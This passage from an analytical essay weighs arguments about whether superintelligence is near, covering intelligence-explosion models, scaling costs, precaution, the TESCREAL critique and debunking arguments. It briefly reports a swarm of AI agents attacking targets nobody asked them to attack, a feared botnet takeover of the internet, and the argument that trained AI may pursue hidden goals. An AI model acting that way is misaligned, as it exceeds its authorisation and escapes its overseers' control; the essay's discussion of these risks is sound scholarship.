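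But a Go program can learn from whether it wins, whereas language models learned most of what they know from human writing. A system that imitates people could well slow down as it runs out of things to imitate. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the present rate of progress, and they doubt that people can produce useful demonstrations for systems more capable than themselves. In mathematics and programming, companies get around this by having models attempt a problem many times, checking the answers by computer, and training the models on whatever worked. Biology has no such quick and reliable check. If progress stalls near the human level, it will probably be in fields like biology, leaving AI far ahead of people in some domains but short of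 superintelligence.

The trend also depends on money. Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the largest models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a training cost of $100 million would rise to over $600 billion in ten years. Spending can't grow like that for long. This weakens any forecast that extends the trend for decades, but it gives some support to those who expect superintelligence soon. If rising investment is going to produce superintelligence, it will more likely do so in the next several years, while spending is still growing quickly, than after that growth slows.

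The argument's main weakness, which the scaling curves share, is that none of the trends shows at what point AI would become superintelligent. The claim that no one has shown why progress should stop is also weaker than it sounds, because no one has shown why it should continue either. The trends make it unreasonable to assume that AI will stay near its present level, but they aren't a safe basis for predicting the year superintelligence will arrive.

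### The paper by 22 researchers

Chan and colleagues combine the two arguments by asking whether data on AI research suggest that the feedback loop Good and Chalmers described would speed up or die away. Their paper came out in September 2026, and its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The company employees signed in a personal capacity, according to a Greek report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

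They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that squeezes years of AI progress into months or less. This definition is weaker than the one used so far, since such a burst could end before it produced superintelligence. They focus on software improvements because a company can use a better program immediately, whereas better chips require new factories.

The first calculation estimates the size of the AI workforce. AI models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 of them a day. In one set of tests, models used around 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens used per task gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. With a margin of error of a factor of ten either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the few thousand people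 who do this work at the leading companies now. The figure assumes that an AI system as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power than today's systems, which may well be wrong.

A huge workforce doesn't guarantee an explosion, because ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues weigh the two effects using *r*, roughly the number of times software quality doubles whenever research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software also means more or better researchers, so each doubling comes faster than the last if *r* is above 1. Progress continues at a steady rate if *r* is exactly 1 and gradually fades if it is below 1.

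Their model can be written as

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

where *A* is the quality of the software, *c* is a constant, *λ* measures how much extra researchers speed things up, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio *λ*/*β* is *r*. This is Bostrom's equation with recalcitrance filled in: it falls as the software improves whenever *λ* is larger than *β*. Chan and colleagues take their estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who in 2025 used the history of three areas of AI research to arrive at central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9.

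Averaging across those areas gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is the recent pace, the second takes 3.4 months and the third takes 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

The result is striking but fragile. If the series continued, all the remaining doublings would take less than two more months in total, and software quality would become infinite. The paper acknowledges that models of this kind break down in the limit, and it reports large uncertainty in *r*. The 90 per cent intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09 in one area, from 0.38 to 2.71 in another and from 1.07 to 3.21 in the last. The first two include values at which there is no explosion. With *r* at 0.73 and *β* at about 1, each doubling would take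 a fifth longer than the one before.

The estimates may also be too high, because some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill credit to researchers may have come from bigger computers. Computing power grew very fast during the years they studied, whereas in a software explosion the computers would stay roughly the same. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and mention errors that could make the estimates too low, such as leaving out improvements made to a model after its main training.

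They are equally frank about other obstacles:

- **Computing power for experiments.** If researchers need larger and larger experiments to find out what works in larger models, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they do.
- **Tasks that are hard to automate.** In theory, fast enough automation elsewhere could make up for these, but there are no data on which tasks will hold out.
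- **Time.** Training a leading model can take three months or more, which is hard to square with a year's progress every five weeks. Companies might get round this by repeatedly improving the same model, though it is unclear how far that would take them.

The authors conclude that there is "a coherent pathway" to an intelligence explosion that fits the existing evidence. They think AI is on track to do most AI research within a few years, and that people should take seriously the chance that it will do all of it. They cite company figures and a tentative extrapolation in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. They say productivity gains so far have not reached the threshold for an explosion, although newer systems are probably getting close. They give neither a probability for an explosion nor a date for superintelligence. They allow that AI might become superhuman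 in a few fields long before it does so generally, and that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technology, because experiments and supply chains take time.

So the paper supports a claim about what could happen, conditional on full automation and on a value of *r* that might be wrong. That is much weaker than the claim that superintelligence is arriving. It still improves on Good's argument, because the paper identifies the number the argument depends on and describes the data needed to determine it.

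### The argument from precaution

Chan and colleagues don't think governments should wait for those data, because laws and safeguards take years to set up and an intelligence explosion might be over sooner. Chalmers had already argued more simply that if there is even a small chance of a singularity, people would do well to think about how to influence it. Most homeowners insure against fire for the same reason, although their house will probably never burn down.

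The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by about a hundred experts, chaired by Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act early, on thin evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, they may leave society unprepared, or find that it is too late to do anything. The dilemma is worst when capabilities jump suddenly, as they would in an intelligence explosion. In an interview with Watson (*«L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années»*), Bostrom called it fortunate that AI has improved year by year, because a sudden discovery would have left much less time to prepare.

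Critics reply that this reasoning would justify any fear. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", a name Yudkowsky coined in 2007. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to repay you with an immense reward. You don't believe him. But he can always promise more, and if you simply multiply the reward by the probability, some promise will be large enough to make you hand over the wallet. That reasoning must be flawed, and an argument for spending money on AI risk that works the same way deserves the same suspicion.

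The usual answer to the comparison with Pascal's mugger is that the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are not tiny. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely it was that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. A risk that large matters even without an immense reward, since even a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone alive comes to about 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. The comparison is fair when applied to some writers on existential risk, who do count future generations and multiply a minute reduction in risk by trillions of possible descendants.

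But an argument that depends on the probability not being tiny needs some reason to believe the probability, since the mugger's victim could also have been talked into saying 5 per cent. Grace's figure is based on opinions that are not very consistent. When her team asked specifically about extinction or loss of power caused by humans failing to control AI, the median rose to 10 per cent, even though this narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. The probability deserves weight only if something supports it, such as the trends or the estimates of *r*. The argument from precaution can help people decide what to do about an uncertain danger, but it adds no evidence that superintelligence is near.

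It also doesn't settle which precautions to take. Reporting requirements and emergency plans are cheap enough to make sense even at a low probability, but halting AI development would cost a great deal and needs a stronger case. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a strategy from the research organisation RAND based on how little anyone knows about the next few years. RAND advises the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open, for instance by developing ways to verify an international agreement it may or may not want to sign.

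Bostrom has shown that calculations of expected losses can also favour building superintelligence. Exame's *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026), a Brazilian report, describes a paper in which he considers only people alive today, all of whom will die without radical advances in medicine. He supposes that a friendly superintelligence would cut the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Building it would then increase people's expected lifespan even if there were a 97 per cent chance that it killed everyone. If people now have about 40 years left on average, a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, which is slightly more. Bostrom doesn't recommend launching superintelligence at once, and his paper is mainly about the best time to do it. But anyone who finds it absurd to accept a 97 per cent risk has a reason to be wary of multiplying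 enormous stakes by guesses, including when the result favours caution.

### Where the proponents disagree

People who take superintelligence seriously disagree about what to do at least as much as about when it will come. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the institute Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They claim that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, but they decline to predict when someone will build one. They think the outcome is easier to foresee than the date, just as anyone can tell that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing the path of each molecule.

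Yudkowsky and Soares argue that because engineers train an AI until it behaves well, rather than writing its goals into it, it may end up pursuing a goal that merely coincided with good behaviour during training. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence. Their argument could be entirely right even if superintelligence is a century away, so critics who treat the book as a failed or extravagant forecast are attacking a prediction it doesn't contain. They would do better to ask whether Yudkowsky and Soares have justified their near-certainty about the outcome.

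Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation. Bostrom describes the same process with much more restraint, as "first stirrings". Amodei also worries about the break-in at Hugging Face, where a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He wants companies to slow down and use the time to make their systems safe, and thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reported that Altman and Musk both endorsed the essay.

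Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on improving later models. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who thinks the race must stop altogether, considers this absurdly little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to brake from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous level. The waits would then total 12 weeks, well short of the year or two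 that Amodei said would make a real difference.

Amodei's September essay also attaches a date to a specific fear, which is rare in this debate. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, or by September 2027, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Because his claim is about capability, the absence of such an attack would be weak evidence against him. But evaluators can test systems for the necessary skills on a sealed network, and if the systems of September 2027 fall far short, he will have been wrong about the pace.

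## The case that superintelligence is an ideology

Evaluators can test a forecast that gives a date, such as Amodei's, but some critics think that checking forecasts one at a time leaves out the more basic question of why so many powerful people came to believe in superintelligence. They trace the belief to eugenics, religion or money.

### The TESCREAL argument

Computer scientist Timnit Gebru, known for her work on bias in algorithms, and philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known version of the argument in a 2024 paper for the journal *First Monday*. Engineers can test a braking system because they know what it should do. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they can't test AGI for safety in the same way because nobody has defined the system. Yet some of the world's richest companies treat building it as an obvious goal. Gebru and Torres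 conclude that the goal came from outside engineering. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary on the website of DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, traces the values behind the goal to "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century".

TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalists here are members of a community around Yudkowsky that tries to reason better. Longtermists believe effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

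The acronym TESCREAL began as a way to save space, as Torres explains in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a conversation with Gebru. Without it, introducing Bostrom would have meant saying that he was a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expected a singularity, was close to the leading cosmist, had ties to the rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism. Other people in the paper would have needed similar introductions.

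Gebru and Torres have better reasons than convenience for treating the seven movements as one. The movements share many members and institutions, as Bostrom's case illustrates. His institute at Oxford shared offices for years with the main organisation of effective altruism. The movements also share a picture of the future, in which people or their successors become digital, live for ever and colonise space. Many of their members think of ethics as maximising some quantity, such as happiness. Torres, who spent years among the longtermists, came to see racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people throughout the community. One of Torres's examples is that leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book about intelligence that discussed racial differences in IQ.

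The remaining argument is common descent, which Torres traces to eugenics. Torres distinguishes two waves. In the first, governments and campaigners tried to change the population by getting some people to have more children and others to have fewer. The second began in the 1970s, when genetic engineering raised the possibility of altering individuals directly. In Torres's account, some first-wave eugenicists came to want a superior species rather than just a better human stock, and the transhumanists of the 1980s combined this aim with second-wave methods. Julian Huxley fits the account well, since he became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years after he published "Transhumanism".

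Ben Goertzel connects these ideas to AGI. He is a cosmist who popularised the term "AGI" and co-edited the first book on it in 2007. Gebru had expected only faint eugenic undertones, and was surprised to find so direct a link: a founder of the field hoped to build posthuman beings that would not be human at all.

More recent evidence of this inheritance comes from 2023, when Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's GPT-4. They took their definition of intelligence from a newspaper statement written by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson and signed by 52 researchers after the outcry over *The Bell Curve*. Critics can reasonably ask whether a definition from that debate suits machines, though GPT-4's answers to the test questions would have been the same under any definition.

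*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) is strongest when it applies its argument to values. It examines Bostrom's 2002 essay on existential risks, which counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. A peaceful and sustainable society that never developed advanced technology would therefore belong in the same category as one that destroyed itself in a nuclear war. Most people would reject that classification if they noticed it. This objection doesn't depend on anyone's intellectual influences, because the definition itself contains the transhumanist assumption. The objection matters to anyone deciding what to hope for or fear, but it has no bearing on how soon a superintelligent machine could exist.

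### Apocalypse and salvation

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found that writers in both groups divide the world into good and evil, feel alienated from it, and expect a new world in which the division disappears and the saved live on in purified bodies. In the technological version, the evil is the ignorance and decay of biological life, and people escape it by moving their minds into machines.

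O'Gieblyn recognised the pattern from experience. She attended a Bible college, lost her faith and then became absorbed in Kurzweil's ideas. She later saw that he had given her back what she had lost, a history with a direction and a promise of resurrection. Oliver Krüger, who studies religion at the University of Fribourg, traces the hope of digital immortality to cybernetics, science fiction and the philosophy of progress as well as Christianity.

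Kurzweil provides plenty of evidence for this religious reading. Fisher and Severini quote him calling the singularity humanity's "destiny", and report that when a documentary maker asked whether God exists, he answered "Not yet". He has also kept his dead father's papers in the hope that a machine could use them to recreate his father. Forecasting computing power doesn't require any of these ideas, but the religious reading explains why they are part of Kurzweil's thinking. It also explains why so many writers on the subject expect either paradise or extinction, with little in between.

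But a prediction can resemble a prophecy of apocalypse and still be sound, as when an astronomer calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth. The resemblance is a reason to look for parts of a prediction that people included only because they long for them. Kurzweil's prediction of immortality is probably one. The feedback loop that Chan and colleagues modelled doesn't seem to be, since they don't promise a paradise or set a date.

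Grba makes a more direct philosophical objection, arguing that both superintelligence and digital immortality depend on computationalism, the theory that the mind is a kind of computer. He places this theory in a tradition of separating mind from body that goes back at least to Descartes. If minds depend on living bodies, uploading a person would fail. The objection is weaker against superintelligence because, as Chalmers replied to Searle, superintelligence depends only on what a machine can do.

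### Who benefits from inevitability

James O'Sullivan argues in the magazine *Noema* that talk of an inevitable superintelligence serves the people building it. If superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, the public has no reason to ask whether companies should build it, only who should build it first. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes how such talk works.

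Ordinary hype fades when a company's product falls short of its promises and disappoints the investors who rushed in for fear of missing out. Belsunces Gonçalves calls the promise of AGI "deep hype" because AGI is supposed to transform civilisation at some vague future time, so almost nothing that happens now can disappoint believers. He contrasts such open-ended technologies with insulin, which had a definite purpose, so everyone would have known if it had failed to treat diabetes.

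He argues that uncertainty helps the companies. Nobody knows exactly what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive or what it will be worth, so each investor can imagine a version worth paying for. Scenarios and metaphors make the imagined machine seem more real. He calls them "sociotechnical fictions", and says people fail to recognise them as fiction because they come with the authority of science. Venture capitalists are used to backing companies that have no profits, on the chance of an enormous return, and the prospect of saving humanity lets them present an extreme gamble as a moral duty.

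This is a good explanation of why companies raised so much money for something they couldn't define. It fits the vaguer statements of 2026, such as Hassabis's "foothills", very well, but it fits less well where proponents make claims that could be proved wrong within a year, as Amodei did about botnets. The companies also sell products that customers use now, so investors don't have to believe in AGI to buy their shares.

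Believing that AGI is inevitable can also help to bring it about. Fisher and Severini point out that anyone who thinks AGI is certain has a strong motive to build it before a rival does. If enough powerful people think this way, their race may produce the machine they expected, much as depositors who fear that a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. This is a serious reason to resist the language of inevitability, but it is awkward for critics who also think superintelligence is a fantasy, because a race can't produce a machine that is impossible to build.

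The argument from interest is harder to test when it has to cover people who say alarming things about their own products. Some critics on the left call this "criti-hype", meaning criticism that helps a company by exaggerating its power. Fisher and Severini quote a different explanation from Marc Andreessen, an investor who opposes regulation. He claims that some of the alarmed executives want rules that would protect a "cartel" of approved suppliers. Either explanation could be true of a particular executive. But if praise, alarm and Huang's reassurances all count as evidence of self-interest, we can't use self-interest to judge which of them is accurate. In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), the left-wing writer Leigh Phillips warns against dismissing the danger because the companies exaggerate. As its title implies, a company can overstate what its product does and still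 be building something dangerous.

### Bernie Sanders

Senator Bernie Sanders brought the argument that superintelligence is an ideology into national politics in October 2026 with an article in *The Atlantic*. According to the Ukrainian outlet Inshe TV, he argued that some of the richest people in Silicon Valley are ready to let machines replace humans as the dominant species. He traced their views to transhumanism, which he said had once been marginal even in Silicon Valley.

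Sanders based this largely on the executives' own words. In 2017 Altman had written that people would be the first species to design their own descendants, and would either fade into a side branch of evolution or merge successfully with machines. In October Musk had described the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a fine outcome for the "biological bootloader", a term that compares people to the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then hands over to it. Musk had used the same comparison as a warning in 2014, when he wrote that he hoped people were not just a bootloader.

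These two examples support Sanders's case, but his example of Amodei is weaker. Amodei had said that nobody knows whether AI models are conscious and that he was open to the possibility, which is very different from wanting them to replace people.

Unlike many who call superintelligence an ideology, Sanders thinks the danger is real. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that in September he had announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. The same month, in In These Times' *Bernie Sanders on Why Superintelligent AI Is an Existential Threat*, he sided with the experts who warn that all of humanity could be at risk. So a person can reject the executives' philosophy entirely and still agree with them about what the machines may be able to do. Sanders thinks the philosophy makes the danger worse, because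 people who don't mind being replaced will take fewer precautions.

### Disputes over the history

The main reply to the TESCREAL argument is that it hides deep disagreements. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, compares Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research indefinitely, with Andreessen, who thinks anyone who delays it will be responsible for deaths it could have prevented. Brennan grants that the two share assumptions, including that human minds are not special and that intelligence descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Likewise, a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both accept liberal democracy, but that wouldn't tell the peasant what either party would do in office.

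Brennan also objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as accepting the rest. Effective altruists, for example, quite often worry about advanced AI without being transhumanists. The objection matters because many of the links in the bundle are between people, who can work in the same office while holding different philosophies.

Torres had already answered part of this in the Truthdig conversation, arguing that the two camps, which Torres calls "doomers" and "accelerationists", want the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Torres has since accused some technologists of "pro-extinctionism", the view that it would be acceptable or even good for digital beings to replace humanity. Torres's answer works as an account of what these people hope for, but it is much weaker as an account of what they will do, because someone who expects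 AGI to kill everyone and someone who expects it to cure cancer will support opposite laws.

Brennan thinks the real dispute between Torres and the longtermists is about facts, because anyone who believes AI might cause human extinction within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy. Gebru remembers hearing more than ten years ago that AI deserved priority even if the chance of disaster was tiny, because so many future lives were at stake. Brennan gives the usual answer to this kind of argument, known as Pascal's mugging, which is that people who reorganise their lives around AI don't think the chance is tiny. Brennan adds that they generally expect it long before 2100.

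In a 2023 reply to Torres's earlier articles, James Hughes, a sociologist and left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh disputed the history. They called the argument a conspiracy theory and defended a tradition of left-wing futurism that it leaves out. The British Marxists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal illustrate their point. Haldane, a biologist, was writing in the 1920s about growing babies outside the womb, and Bernal, a physicist, imagined brains living on in mechanical bodies. This shows that transhumanist ideas did not belong to one political camp. It doesn't rule out a connection with eugenics, since many British socialists of that generation were eugenicists too.

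Other historians trace the belief to other sources. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, an interview with Hedges, Jill Lepore of Harvard connects the technology leaders' views to science fiction and to the technocracy movement, which wanted engineers to run society. Musk's grandfather was a leader of that movement in Canada. The belief may well have several sources, but each additional one makes it harder to attribute the belief's character to any one of them. The central argument came from Turing and Good, not from the transhumanists.

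### From origin to falsehood

Even if Gebru and Torres were right about every link, it would not follow that superintelligence is impossible or far away. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream was not a good reason to believe the idea, but chemists had other reasons once they had tested it. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, in which someone thinks of an idea, from the context of justification, in which people assess the reasons for it.

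Statistics is a harder test than benzene, because its origins are shameful. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", developed the ideas of correlation and regression while studying heredity. Karl Pearson, who devised the chi-squared test, was the first Galton Professor of Eugenics at University College London. Ronald Fisher, who created much of modern experimental design, later held the same chair. Medical researchers use these men's methods to test whether drugs work, and nobody thinks a drug trial is invalid because Pearson was a eugenicist.

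Pearson's beliefs affected some of his conclusions. In 1925 he and Margaret Moul published a study of Jewish immigrant children in London, in which they declared the children inferior on average to native children and used this to argue against immigration. Later researchers rejected the conclusion but kept the methods, whose algebra was sound. Eugenics had distorted the choice of question and the reading of the results. By analogy, a critic who suspects that ideology has distorted the case for superintelligence should look less at the scaling curves than at the step from a falling error rate to "intelligence".

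The analogy only partly helps proponents. Statisticians who despised eugenics have tested Pearson's methods for more than a century. The forecast of an intelligence explosion has no such record, so proponents can't yet cite its success as a reason to disregard its origins.

There is also a stronger argument from origins, which doesn't commit the genetic fallacy. Philosophers call it a debunking argument, and it runs roughly like this:

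1. A person holds a belief because of some cause.
2. That cause would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. The person has no other good reason for the belief.
4. The belief is therefore unjustified.

The philosopher Richard Joyce illustrates the idea with a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. If you learned that someone had once slipped you this pill, and you had no other source for the belief, you should stop being confident of it until you had looked it up. The belief would turn out to be true, because Napoleon did lose. Even a successful debunking argument only removes a reason for belief and leaves open whether the belief is true.

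The argument works well against anyone who thinks superintelligence is near because Musk or Altman said so. Both men have so much money and reputation at stake that they might well have said it whatever the evidence, so their claims are weak evidence. The argument also works against the part of Kurzweil's vision that comes from wanting to escape death. It fails against anyone who has independent evidence, because the third premise is then false. Kaplan and his co-authors could measure how their models improved, and other researchers could repeat the measurements, whatever results anyone hoped for.

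People's hopes have more influence on their beliefs when the evidence leaves more open. A proponent's background matters little to the claim that AI has improved quickly, because there is plenty of evidence for it. But there is little evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, so a predicted date has to rest partly on something else, which can include the proponent's hopes.

Fisher and Severini point to Bostrom's 2014 book, which rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts instead. Only 31 per cent of the people Bostrom and Vincent Müller approached for their survey replied, and about 68 per cent of those who did came from conferences that the survey's organisers had run. Fisher and Severini suspect that many respondents had absorbed their expectations from the singularity movement. If so, Bostrom was treating the movement's beliefs as expert opinion.

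The survey allows a rough check of this suspicion. The median participant in a conference on AGI gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. Among respondents from a list of the hundred most cited AI researchers, the median year was 2050. So the first group's background may have moved the date by about ten years, which is enough to matter but far too little to explain the whole belief. The check is weak because only 29 of the hundred replied, and they may also have been unusually interested in the subject.

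### Bengio's change of view

Yoshua Bengio has been on both sides of this debate. In *Superintelligence*, an undated blog post, he complained about headlines predicting that AI would overtake the human brain by 2029 or be a billion times smarter by mid-century, and wrote that there was "no scientific basis for making such predictions". The post discusses an article in the Montreal newspaper *La Presse* from 23 January 2022, so he almost certainly wrote it in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November.

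In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In July he told a US Senate committee that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few years or decades.

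Bengio's change of mind is hard to fit into the TESCREAL story. He had spent his career on neural networks and changed his mind after seeing what a new kind of system could do, so he was responding to something besides ideology. He has received money from people who worry about superintelligence, including a donation from Tallinn to LawZero, the safety research organisation Bengio launched in 2025. But that donation came two years after he changed his mind, so it can't have been the reason.

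His change was also smaller than it looks. In the 2022 post, he said that people will be able to build AI smarter than themselves, and he called for immediate regulation because nobody knows how fast progress will be. He rejected precise dates and any certainty that AI could become "wildly more intelligent" than people. ChatGPT gave him good reason to think AI was advancing faster than he had expected, but no way to calculate when superintelligence would arrive. The paper he signed with Chan and colleagues in 2026 gives no date, so it is consistent with his earlier objection to precise dates. His Senate testimony fits that objection less well, though "a few years or decades" is too broad a range to be the kind of precision he had mocked.

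Bengio says he used to pay too little attention to the dangers of AI partly because he wanted to feel good about his work. If that wish can make a scientist underestimate AI, then anyone looking for hidden motives has to examine the skeptics as well as the proponents.

### The critics' own motives

Critics of superintelligence have motives too. Torres told Sirius, in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, that they first came across transhumanism in the mid-2000s and published a critique of it before being drawn in. Someone who has left a movement may know it unusually well, or may need to believe it was worse than it was. Gebru left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, and says that money and attention for AGI are "preventing me from doing my job". Sanders has campaigned against billionaires for decades. Brennan,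 who defends the effective altruists, wrote for *Asterisk*, a magazine with roots in that movement.

None of this shows that any of them is wrong. Gebru's complaint could be accurate and also serve her interests, and so could Altman's predictions. Fisher and Severini report that Hinton jokingly puts the difference between optimists and pessimists down to temperament, and calls himself "mildly depressed". If he were more cheerful, that would not be evidence against his fears.

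### Assumptions about history

Fisher and Severini scrutinise both sides of the debate equally, the "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and the "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. They argue that everyone in the debate has to answer three questions, usually without saying so: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress will accelerate, stay steady or stall. They hold that none of the answers can be scientifically proven, so computer scientists have no special authority to give them.

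Their best example is a quarrel between Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data Kurzweil used in *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil sees an exponential curve, but Modis sees the middle of an S-curve that will soon flatten. Both assume that a single kind of curve fits very different parts of history. This assumption has misled Modis too, which shows that a sceptic can extrapolate as rashly as a believer. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use in the United States and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent of the population. He called the forecast notional, but internet use has since passed 90 per cent.

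Fisher and Severini place the heavier burden on the transformationalists, who need favourable answers to all three questions. That is fair to anyone who calls superintelligence inevitable, but too demanding for someone who says only that it may well come soon, because steady progress could also produce it soon if little more is needed.

They also go too far in treating the third question as beyond evidence. Their three possible futures, in which obstacles grow faster than innovations, keep pace with them or fall behind, closely resemble the cases where *r* is below, equal to or above 1. Chan and colleagues have estimates of *r*, and better data would improve them. Fisher and Severini themselves cite a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity halves about every 13 years. That is evidence that ideas get harder to find, though it doesn't settle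 whether AI could add researchers fast enough to compensate.

Estimates of *r* currently fall on both sides of 1, so people who choose a side are relying partly on what they already believed about history. Knowing where those beliefs came from can reveal an assumption that nobody has defended, such as Kurzweil's expectation that a new technology will always arrive in time. It can also explain what people want a superintelligent machine for, which the public has good reason to ask before letting them build one. It also shows when agreement is weak evidence, since two forecasters who both learned from Kurzweil to expect exponential curves provide little more evidence than one. Bengio's agreement with Yudkowsky that the danger is serious counts for more, because he reached that view in a different way.

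## The case that the claims are not scientific

Some critics object to the claims themselves, regardless of who believes them or why. They doubt that intelligence is something a machine could simply have much more of, that machines could improve themselves fast enough to cause an intelligence explosion, and that any observation could prove the claims wrong.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

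Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, wrote that "there is no ladder of intelligence" in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website, The Technium. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is not very intelligent in most other ways. A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. Kelly concluded that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He expected AI systems to exceed people in many respects, but no single system to exceed them in all, because engineers always have to trade one strength against another.

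A contributor to the online magazine Persuasion takes the objection further and thinks intelligence is a subjective judgement, like "beauty" or "virtue". *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, published in Notes from the Circus in December 2026, makes the narrower objection that Altman and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assume a single scale on which equal steps are equal amounts of intelligence, without showing that one exists. Altman has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschool child and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student.

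Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has been sceptical of AI doom since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes the danger seriously, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined because he considers such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and gave his arguments in writing instead. He first argued that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. Pinker thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

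According to the Chinese report *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, from IT之家, Pinker admitted in the same letter that he had underestimated how capable language models would become. That error is consistent with his argument, since a mechanism can solve more problems than anyone expected, but it is a reason to be wary when he suggests which problems will stay out of reach.

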